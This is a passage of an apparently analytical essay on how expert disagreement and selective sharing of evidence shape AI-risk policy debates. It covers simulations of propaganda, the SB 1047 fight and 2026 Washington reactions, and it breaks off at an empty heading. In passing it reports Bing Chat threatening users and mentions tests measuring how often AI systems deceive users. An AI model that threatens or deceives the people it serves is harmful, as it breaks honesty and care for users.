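Policymakers can easily mistake "no consensus", a true description of the expert panel, for a finding about the risk. ExxonMobil encouraged that mistake about climate change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that the company publicly called climate projections uncertain or speculative, contrary to its own findings. The AI case differs because nobody is known to have a private calculation that settles how large the risk of extinction is. People who say that experts disagree about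 this risk are right, and they mislead only when they treat the disagreement as an argument for one particular policy.

### A simulation of selective sharing

In 1954 the US tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. This is *selective sharing*, which means passing on only the favourable results from other people's genuine research. Its effect is hard to judge because smoking was already part of the culture and the industry also gave politicians money. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) therefore used a computer simulation in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* to study selection separately from those influences.

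The simulated scientists choose between two actions. Action A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Action B is new, and the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. In fact it is better, with a success rate of 0.5 + *ε*, where *ε* is a small number such as 0.05. Each scientist starts with a random credence (degree of belief) that B is the better action. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, *n*, while the others stay with A and learn nothing new. All of them then update their credences using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. A run ends when every scientist is at least 99% sure that B is better or all of them have stopped trying it.

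The scientists revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose that *ε* is 0.05, so that B succeeds 55% of the time if it is better and 45% of the time if it is worse, and that someone with a credence of 25% that B is better hears that it succeeded in four trials out of ten. That result is 0.67 times as likely if B is better as if it is worse, so her odds of 1 to 3 shrink by that factor and her credence falls to 18%. Six successes would have raised it to 33%.

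Policymakers in the simulation do no research. Each listens to some of the scientists and updates in the same way. They all start out skeptical of B, with a credence between 0 and 0.5. Weatherall and colleagues then add a propagandist who wants them to believe in A. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends all the policymakers the ones in which B failed more often than it succeeded, but doesn't make up results or influence the scientists. The policymakers treat what they receive from the propagandist like any other evidence.

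The policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist. When there was one, under many settings, the scientists became sure of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. These results exclude the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer, which were never more than 10% of the total.

A propagandist can mislead policymakers using only true results, because some honest studies favour the wrong answer by chance. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of honest ten-trial studies will show fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists testing B therefore give the propagandist about five misleading studies to share each round. Measured in log odds, which Bayes' rule adds up across studies, each of these moves a policymaker about three times as far from the truth as an average study moves her towards it. The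 propagandist's five studies therefore cancel out the full reports of nearly 16 scientists. A policymaker who hears from the propagandist and only ten of the twenty scientists will drift towards the wrong answer.

Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's credence in B after each round is her previous credence multiplied by two factors. The scientists' factor is always above 1 and the propagandist's is always below 1, so the propagandist is winning whenever their product is less than 1.

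### What makes selective sharing work

In the simulation, listening to more scientists always helped the policymakers. The propagandist was effective partly because a policymaker could hear of the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist, and count it twice. When the simulation prevented this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, particularly over policymakers who consulted many scientists.

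A large effect is harder to hide than a small one. If B succeeds 70% of the time instead of 55%, fewer than 5% of ten-trial studies point the wrong way, and the propagandist has little to share. Larger studies also leave the propagandist less to share. With a success rate of 55%, about 13% of 100-trial studies point the wrong way, and fewer than 0.1% of 1,000-trial studies do. When each of the twenty scientists runs 100 trials, a policymaker needs to listen to only two of them for their evidence to outweigh the propagandist's.

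A larger scientific community can leave policymakers more misled. Policymakers have limited time, so they may listen to the same number of scientists however many there are. The additional scientists then mainly help the propagandist, who has more misleading results to choose from.

Slow agreement among scientists can also do harm. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had found in earlier simulations that scientists often reach the truth more reliably when information travels slowly between them, because an early run of bad luck is less likely to mislead everyone at once. But delay also gives the propagandist more rounds in which to share bad results. Weatherall and colleagues compared a ring, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, with a network in which everyone hears from everyone and agreement comes sooner. Policymakers did better with the faster network when B was only slightly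 better and the studies were small. When B was much better and the studies were larger, they did better with the ring, because the scientists' evidence was outweighing the propagandist's and slower agreement gave it more time to persuade them.

Weatherall and colleagues also tested biased production, in which the propagandist pays for its own studies and publishes only those that suit it. Its methods are as sound as anyone else's. Suppose it can afford 1,000 trials of B, which succeeds 55% of the time. A single large study would almost certainly favour B, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish. A thousand studies of one trial each would yield about 450 failures, and publishing only those would make it look as if B never worked. No journal would print a study that small, but even in less extreme cases the propagandist does best by running the smallest studies that journals will accept.

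Selective sharing was often more effective than biased production, especially when there were many scientists and the problem was hard. It is also cheaper, and the results come from independent scientists, so nobody can dismiss them because of who funded them.

Journalists can unintentionally slow learning by balancing their coverage. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way. In another version of the simulation, the policymakers got all their information from a journalist who reported one result for B and one for A in each round, reusing an old result when one side had no new one. Their beliefs were never more accurate than with a journalist who reported two results at random or one who reported every result, and they were often much less accurate. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because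 the results in favour of B were stronger on average, but much more slowly.

As remedies, Weatherall and colleagues suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing. They accept that a model cannot prove the tobacco campaign worked this way. Their case rests on both the simulation and the historical record, which shows that the industry shared research selectively and that regulation came late.

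### Where the simulation does not fit AI risk

An expert's estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe is a judgement, not the result of a repeatable experiment. In the simulation, every result comes from the same underlying process, so the complete set of results points to the truth. Hearing all ten members of the panel would tell the legislator what the experts think, but they could all be wrong in the same direction, especially if they have read the same papers. Asking a thousand more would measure expert opinion more precisely without necessarily getting closer to the actual risk. Increasing the sample size was one of the most effective defences in the simulation, but it cannot make an individual judgement more reliable.

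The simulation also has a known right answer, and the propagandist always argues against it. With AI, nobody knows whether 0.01% or 80% is closer to the true risk. Someone who shows a legislator only the low estimates, or only the high ones, distorts her picture of expert opinion but may by luck move her closer to the right estimate. The mathematics is the same whether the propagandist is trying to calm people or frighten them.

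The model fits better where AI research produces repeatable results, such as in tests of how often a system deceives its users. These results vary by chance, and an advocate can share only the reassuring ones or only the worrying ones. But the model still assumes that the propagandist cannot influence the scientists. *Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) argues that a minority who resist the evidence can affect the beliefs of scientists as well as those of the public.

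### Choosing researchers instead of results

A funder can also shape the evidence before there are results to share. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so drugs that suppressed the irregularity seemed likely to prevent heart attacks. Researchers disagreed about how to test this. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard counted deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks.

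Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies. Researchers who kept their funding published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their quick measure gradually became standard, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had caused tens of thousands of deaths, possibly hundreds of thousands.

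The companies did not have to corrupt anyone. Morganroth held the same views before they paid him, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner use the term *industrial selection* for cases where a company finds researchers whose methods already favour its product and gives them the resources to do more research.

Their simulation has 20 researchers comparing a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher uses a method that makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look good enough. The extra data influence other researchers, and newcomers are more likely to learn their methods from productive researchers. The more the company spent, the less often the researchers reached the right conclusion.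 If they had all started with the same method, the company could not have favoured some over others, and its money would not have had this effect.

When a public agency funded the most productive researchers, the bias became worse, because company money had already made the researchers the company favoured productive. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in deciding whom to support.

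An industry can also choose to support sound research on a different subject. Weatherall and colleagues mention Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry supported his work because it drew attention away from cigarettes as a cause of the disease.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) contends that AI companies directly influence the evidence about AI, and industrial selection may be one way they do so. A foundation that fears human extinction could have a similar effect by funding researchers who already expect AI to escape human control. Anyone looking for bad motives or double standards would probably find none in either case, because the researchers would be saying what they had always believed.

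### When a wary listener can undo selection

The simulated policymakers do not consider why the propagandist sends them only failures. Economists who study disclosure usually assume that listeners would consider this. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but may not lie about it. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she assumes the worst about it, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

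The same reasoning works for the ten experts. Suppose the legislator knows there are ten answers, and a lobbyist against the safety rule shows her the five lowest. She assumes the other five are all 100%, which makes the mean about 50%. The lobbyist gains by also showing her the answer of 5%, since that brings the mean down to 41%. Each further answer helps him in the same way. Even the 80% is worth revealing, because it is lower than the 100% she assumed and reduces the mean from 18% to 16%.

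The same kind of wariness would protect policymakers from the simulated propagandist if they knew how many studies there were. Suppose twenty scientists have each tried B ten times. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about five of the twenty studies will show more failures than successes. If it succeeds only 45% of the time, about ten will. Now suppose the propagandist sends a policymaker five bad results to lower her confidence in B. If she knows that these are all the bad results out of twenty, she can infer that B probably works, and her credence should rise from 25% to more than 80%.

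Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and showed that the salesman can then present the most favourable ones. In practice, a legislator may have time for only three of the ten answers, and the lobbyist will then show her 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5%. If she is wary, she won't take these as typical, and she can work out that the other seven are at least 0.5%, but she can't tell whether they are close to 1% or close to 80%.

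People are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple disclosure game in which one player decided whether to reveal private information to another. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. A legislator who votes on AI once every few years gets little such feedback.

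Listeners have no reason to suspect selective sharing if they do not know that somebody had information to share. *Who Should Know What and Why?* (Ndiaye 2026) reports an experiment on this situation with 1,200 US adults. Participants learned four verified statistics about immigration, two that supported their own policy views and two that did not. They then decided which to pass on to people who had the facts wrong and who would never find out that anyone had chosen what to share with them. Most participants were fairly honest, and shared even unwelcome facts more than 80% of the time. But they were about 8 percentage points more likely to share a fact that supported their side. The gap grew to about 16 points when the recipients were going to divide a donation between a group that favours immigration and one that opposes it. Most of the increase came from withholding unwelcome facts.

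Ndiaye's paper is an early draft, and immigration is a more partisan subject than AI risk has generally been. Still, the participants were ordinary people with no financial stake in what the recipients believed, and they became more selective when a political decision depended on those beliefs. Professional advocates on either side of AI policy have stronger reasons to be selective.

### When rival advocates help

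*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between advocates helps a decision-maker. If she understands the subject and the advocates' interests, she may not need competition, because she can draw the right conclusions from what a single advocate leaves out. A decision-maker who lacks that understanding can't generally count on competition to make up for it, but it can if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

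One of the conditions, as the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, is that at least one of the parties must want the truth known, whatever it is. With the panel of ten, a lobbyist and a campaigner would meet this condition if each could present as much as they liked. The lobbyist would show the five low answers and the campaigner the five high ones, so even an unsuspecting legislator would see all ten. The condition fails if only one of them can afford to attend the hearing, and it also fails for any fact that would embarrass them both.

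Limited time is also a problem. If each side may call two witnesses, the legislator will hear estimates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 40% and 80%. Neither side has reason to call the experts who said 3% or 5%, so she may well conclude that the field consists of two hostile camps. If she knows there were ten experts and each side chose its most extreme ones, she can work out that the other six estimates lie between 0.1% and 40%. The mean must then be at least 12%, which justifies the safety rule if she goes by the mean. But the median could be anywhere from 0.1% to 40%, and she would need the missing estimates to find it.

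## Disagreement as a reason to delay AI regulation

Opponents of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 argued in 2024 mainly that there was too little evidence of catastrophic risk, and said much less about disagreement among experts. In September 2026, when the heads of AI companies were asking for regulation, President Trump and his adviser David Sacks mostly attacked the motives behind the warnings. Clear appeals to expert disagreement as a reason for delay are therefore harder to find than the comparison with tobacco suggests, although some opponents quoted research very selectively.

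### The letters against SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and take reasonable care to prevent it. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also included protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

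On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Wiener to put the bill aside for further study. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy". She contrasted "hypothetical" existential risks with harms that people were already suffering, such as discrimination and misinformation. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" for mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. Her only reference for this was a paper by Sayash Kapoor and others about openly released models, although the bill also covered closed models.

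"Little evidence of harm" can mean that no disaster has happened yet, or that researchers have tested the models and found them unable to help anyone cause one. No disaster had happened by 2024, but that is true of any unprecedented danger before it first occurs. Test results showing that the models could not help cause a disaster would have been a much better reason to wait, and the tests in SB 1047 were a way to find out whether they could. Lofgren objected that no standardised tests existed yet, so developers could not comply with any confidence.

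Eight Democratic members of Congress, including Lofgren, repeated the sentence about scientific evidence in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a report carried by Government Technology, called this an unusual step into state politics. Several signatories represented Silicon Valley.

Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) came closest to arguing from disagreement. Anna Eshoo was another of the eight. The two wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the State Assembly, that there was "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" about scope, taxonomies and definitions. From this they concluded that "there is simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. This does not follow, because researchers can disagree about how to classify AI risks and still agree that a model which explains how to make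 nerve gas is dangerous.

Their choice of witness was selective too. They mentioned fifteen committee hearings since 2019 that had dealt with AI risks, and singled out the testimony of the linguist Emily Bender, which they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. They left out the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* of 7 August (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), in which four senior academics supported the bill and called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". But that letter was also addressed to Rivas, so the omission can hardly have misled him.

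Much of Lofgren and Eshoo's case did not depend on expert opinion. They expected the bill to discourage companies from releasing models openly, thought Congress should set the rules, and worried about America's lead over China. They also supported the whistleblower protections and a new public reporting requirement, which suggests they did not oppose all regulation.

A letter from industry groups is a clearer case of cherry-picking. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, and seven other organisations told Newsom that the harms were "entirely theoretical". They said that "the latest independent academic research" had concluded that models like ChatGPT cannot acquire new skills and so pose no existential threat. Their only reference was an item on the news site ScienceDaily. They did not mention that most of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey had put the chance of extinction or a similar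 outcome at 5% or more. The research was also irrelevant to the bill, which the groups themselves described as aimed at mass-casualty weapons, because a model does not have to learn anything on its own to help somebody build such a weapon.

### What Newsom said in his veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the State Senate, he objected mainly to how it selected models (Newsom, 2024). He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and would give the public "a false sense of security". The bill would also, he said, apply strict standards to large models doing harmless things. He did not claim that experts were divided or that the danger was imaginary.

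He did ask for more evidence, writing that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and should take account of how AI's capabilities were developing. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

Critics of the veto have made it sound more dismissive than it was. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell write that Newsom opposed the bill by stressing that nobody had yet observed the risks it addressed. They join his phrase about empirical evidence to another from later in the message and omit his sentence about not waiting for a catastrophe. They warn readers against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context, but that warning also applies to their quotation of Newsom.

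Senator Scott Wiener rejected the criticism. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from his office, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" because leading AI experts had helped to write it. The release adds that the two most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, backed the bill, and that 70% of AI researchers in a recent survey wanted safety to have more priority. It names none of the academics who opposed the bill, and neither side gave the governor a fair summary of expert opinion.

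### A high standard of evidence

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published a more careful argument for caution about legislation, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that the field "lacks consensus on the evidence base", and used the fight over SB 1047 as their example. People disagreed about which risks mattered most, when they would arrive and who should deal with them. The researchers therefore argued that if policymakers wanted "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

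Lack of consensus is not enough to justify delaying AI regulation, because the right standard of evidence depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A high standard makes sense if mistaken restrictions would be very harmful, and Bommasani and colleagues say that significant laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. But inaction without a clear understanding may equally do more harm than good.

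Much therefore depends on the meaning of "highly committal", which they do not define. Suppose that wrongly making a company register its model does 1 unit of harm, and that wrongly leaving a dangerous model unregistered does 99. Registration is then worth requiring if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. Wrongly banning the same model might do hundreds of times as much harm as wrongly requiring registration, in which case a ban would need far stronger evidence. Bommasani and colleagues seem to accept something like the idea that weaker measures need less evidence. They ask for more transparency, think a registry of capable models might help, and want an early-warning system "as soon as possible".

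They also propose a blueprint matching possible findings, such as a particular dangerous capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a capability will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. This is close to a decision rule, and a group that only wanted to delay action would have little reason to suggest one. Waiting under such a rule can be rational if informative tests are coming.

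Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, drew a narrower conclusion from similar premises. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*. He wrote that discussion of that risk was still "based on research questions and hypotheticals". He added that a "highly respected collection of organized experts", apparently Bommasani and colleagues, had said the same.

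Bommasani and colleagues define marginal risk as the additional risk from AI compared with existing technology such as search engines, while Casado defines it as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change of policy. If terrorists with a search engine had a 1% chance of making a working biological weapon, and an AI model raised it to 3%, the marginal risk in the first sense would be two percentage points, which could justify a good deal of regulation. In Casado's sense there might be none, because bioterrorism is an old kind of threat. Casado also left out the experts' requests for transparency and early warnings, which makes his use of their paper a mild form of selective sharing.

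Casado also applied a double standard to evidence. He dismissed warnings as hypothetical, but concluded that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" from a few reassuring cases: the language model GPT-2, which some people had thought too dangerous to release, and the deepfakes that people had wrongly expected to sway the 2024 presidential election. Failed predictions are a fair reason to doubt the people who made them, but they do not show what more capable models will do.

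At a conference a few days earlier, he said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias: "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation" (Fortune, 2024). He admitted that he had been driving the conversation about SB 1047.

### Whether waiting produces evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the evidence itself is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot openly racist sentences from a language model, but have more trouble with the subtle associations that remain after training has removed them.

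The people who produce the evidence may have their own blind spots. Researchers who examined 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that the papers emphasised technical performance far more than ethics or users' rights. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to another study that Casper and colleagues cite, a large majority of computer science professors had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money.

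Their example of an unprecedented harm is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those nine flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would happen 39% of the time. Casado's argument from GPT-2 and its successors has the same weakness, and it is weaker still because each new model is more capable than the ones before it.

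All these biases make AI look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues do not discuss funders who expect danger and could bias the evidence the other way. Their list is a good reason to doubt that a lack of evidence of danger means AI is safe, but it does not show how large the risk is.

In the second, more practical part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They argue that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation, which makes companies record and report what they know. Without such a duty, companies have a motive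 to write down as little as possible. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's helpful email about a design fault can later be used against the company in court.

They consider two objections. The first is that paperwork is a burden, and they answer that large developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that the information might lead to stricter laws. They accept that it might, but say that people would then be acting on evidence, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy want. This is a convincing answer to a legislator, but it will not reassure a company that expects the evidence to be unfavourable. Companies may therefore resist even light reporting rules while still saying they want policy based on evidence.

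SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models, which would have produced some of the evidence that Lofgren found missing. It also included a duty of reasonable care, which could have made developers liable for harm. Her objection that the science was weak was a reasonable argument against liability but a much weaker one against testing. The veto blocked both requirements, and in 2025 California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, that focuses on transparency.

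### Similar words and unlisted employers

Casper and colleagues also compare the language of the AI debate with that of earlier industries. They print three passages with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess who was speaking. The passages come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the letter that Lofgren and her colleagues sent to Newsom. In all three, the writers say that current evidence does not justify action.

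The resemblance is real, but blacking out the subject exaggerates it. Lofgren had used almost the same words in her letter of 7 August, in a passage about the risks of releasing models openly. In the next sentence she cited a federal report from July, in which a government agency, after a public consultation, advised monitoring open models and not restricting them for the time being. Readers of the blacked-out version cannot tell that an official assessment supported her.

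Similar wording is also poor evidence of a similar motive, because honest people ask for evidence too. Suppose 90% of companies with a danger to hide would call for more research before regulation, and 80% of honest opponents would do the same. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, hearing the call should raise the probability of a hidden danger from 50% to only 53%. Casper and colleagues themselves say that people who call for evidence-based AI policy are a varied group and often disagree with one another.

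Casper and colleagues make a more specific complaint about undisclosed interests. The article by Bommasani and colleagues did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others were cofounders of World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which future AI rules might affect. Casper and colleagues say the omission fell short of ethical standards for an openly political article, since policymakers might have read it differently had they known about these ties.

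The authors responded in October 2024 by adding a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article expressed only their personal views, but they did not name those authors or the companies. When Bommasani and most of the group restated their case in 2025, they listed many of their commercial ties, including World Labs and Together AI. They also acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and suggested that governments treat expert disagreement as a reason to gather evidence faster.

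The omission was an easily avoidable fault, but it does not show that the argument was a cover for commercial interests. Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for the other twelve authors, and some of the group's proposals, such as reporting duties for advanced models, would have burdened those companies.

### Resistance in Washington in late 2026

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, the heads of several AI companies appeared to agree that their industry needed regulation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Opponents of regulation reportedly made several kinds of statements, and only appeals to disagreement among experts would count as strategic use of it. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) recorded what Trump and Sacks said, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026)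 reported the position of Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House.

| Speaker | Statement | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The warnings are part of a "sick conspiracy" | Attack on motive |
| Trump | It is odd for company heads to seek rules that could cripple their own firms | Attack on motive |
| Trump | Slowing down would waste America's lead over China | China |
| Trump | "The robots will not be taking over" | Denial of the risk |
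| Sacks | A well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" is behind the alarm | Attack on motive |
| Sacks and his podcast co-hosts | The alarm may be a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI | Attack on motive |
| Johnson | He prefers a "partnership" with AI companies | Who should make the rules |

None of these is an appeal to expert disagreement. Someone who says that experts disagree accepts that their opinions matter, whereas Trump put the warnings in the same category as the investigation into his links with Russia. The change from 2024 may also reflect who was giving the warnings. When the people building the technology describe a danger, it is harder to call it speculative and easier to ask what they stand to gain. But reporters tend to quote the most colourful remarks, so opponents may have made quieter appeals to disagreement that went unreported.

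People on the other side also attacked the companies' motives. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators said the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. That suspicion is more plausible than a conspiracy against the president, because companies often prefer rules they have helped to write, but it is not evidence of whether the warnings are true.

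Headlines about a lack of "consensus" in September 2026 referred to disagreement among politicians. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) said consensus was elusive because Trump opposed regulation. Gold and Wu described a dispute about what the rules should contain. OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. However, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

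In late November the debate turned to what the companies knew. Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The next day, Mills (2026) wrote in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that top Democrats were demanding new restrictions. If employees have seen worrying results that outsiders have not, a lack of public evidence is a weaker reason for delay than it was in 2024, because the evidence might exist only inside the companies.

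### Who brings evidence to regulators

Individual letters cannot show whether industry generally uses evidence differently from everyone else. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in public comments from 40 dockets (files on a proposed rule or a request for information) at ten US federal agencies. After removing very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its performance against comments they had annotated by hand.

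They examined the theory of *information capture*, in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can, and found the opposite. They estimate that in a comment of average length, a business cites about four sources, a trade association nearly seven, and a university or civil society group more than nine. Only private individuals cite fewer than businesses, at two or three. Universities cite research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which rely mostly on websites.

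Trade associations cite legal sources about three times as often as businesses do, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies are writing informally and leaving the formal case to their associations. If so, counting only companies' own citations understates how much evidence industry as a whole supplies.

Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Only 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of these, 13 were civil society groups, 10 were businesses, 9 were universities and 6 were trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. In their discussion, Tran and colleagues write that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their results show that universities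 do.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the businesses' behaviour "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and that these calls may be a way of delaying regulation. The charge of inconsistency is fair if the same companies made the calls. The claim about delay goes beyond the data, because they did not record whether a comment supported or opposed a rule, or what it used each source to show. A company might cite little because it is describing its own products. Tran and colleagues also call civil society groups "honest brokers", people who widen the choices open to policymakers, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a group can do that and still leave out the evidence against its position.

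Influence may also take forms that counting citations would miss. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, describes 27 patterns of corporate influence on AI policy. Tran and colleagues cite it for the view that companies can shape policy by influencing how evidence is produced and framed, before anyone writes a comment.

To detect cherry-picking, researchers would have to compare the sources people cite with the ones they leave out. Tran and colleagues mention a study that came closer to doing this. Alexander Furnas and others examined the research cited by US congressional committees and think tanks on the two sides of politics, and found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. Some of that gap must come from the two sides working on different subjects, but it is hard to explain all of it that way, and both sides seem to be selecting their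 sources.

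## Disagreement as a reason to regulate AI

Advocates of AI regulation also quote selectively, usually from the more worried experts. Several have overstated what the AI Impacts surveys found. This was often unnecessary, because a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a rule even when most experts think the loss is unlikely.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, asked readers to imagine an asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He then wrote that half of AI researchers give AI the same chance of causing human extinction. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, built a popular talk around a similar sentence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that over 700 top academics had answered the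 question about extinction from AI.

Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traced the claim it disputes to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. The survey was sent to 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Of these, 162 answered a question about how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of them (81) said 10% or more.

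The "half" was therefore half of 162 respondents, who were asked about a single outcome that included disempowerment as well as extinction. Tegmark and Harris also left out a question about AI advances in general, to which the median answer among another 149 people was 5%. Even if the 162 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

Sundin makes a mistake in the other direction. He divides 162 by 4,271 and reports a response rate of 4%, as if everyone else had declined to answer. But Grace and colleagues explain that they gave many questions only to random subsets of participants. The survey's response rate was 17%, which is still low, and unworried people may have been less willing to finish. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods works through a pessimistic case, in which the least worried 5% quit early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped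 the second extinction question. Both medians would still be 5%. This case does not cover people who never opened the survey.

Another question from 2022 would have supported a more careful version of the claim. It asked 559 people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave at least 10% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a quarter gave it 0%. In 2023, when 2,704 people answered the same question, the share who gave it at least 10% fell to 38%.

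*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still opens with the 48% figure. The page also quotes a remark from 2025, so it was still being updated after the lower figure appeared.

People who doubt the risk can cite a different survey. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that "our survey suggests not". In that survey, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Answers to an open question like this show what comes to mind first. Someone can be most worried about misinformation and still give extinction a 10% chance, so the two surveys do not contradict each other.

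### Averages and famous names

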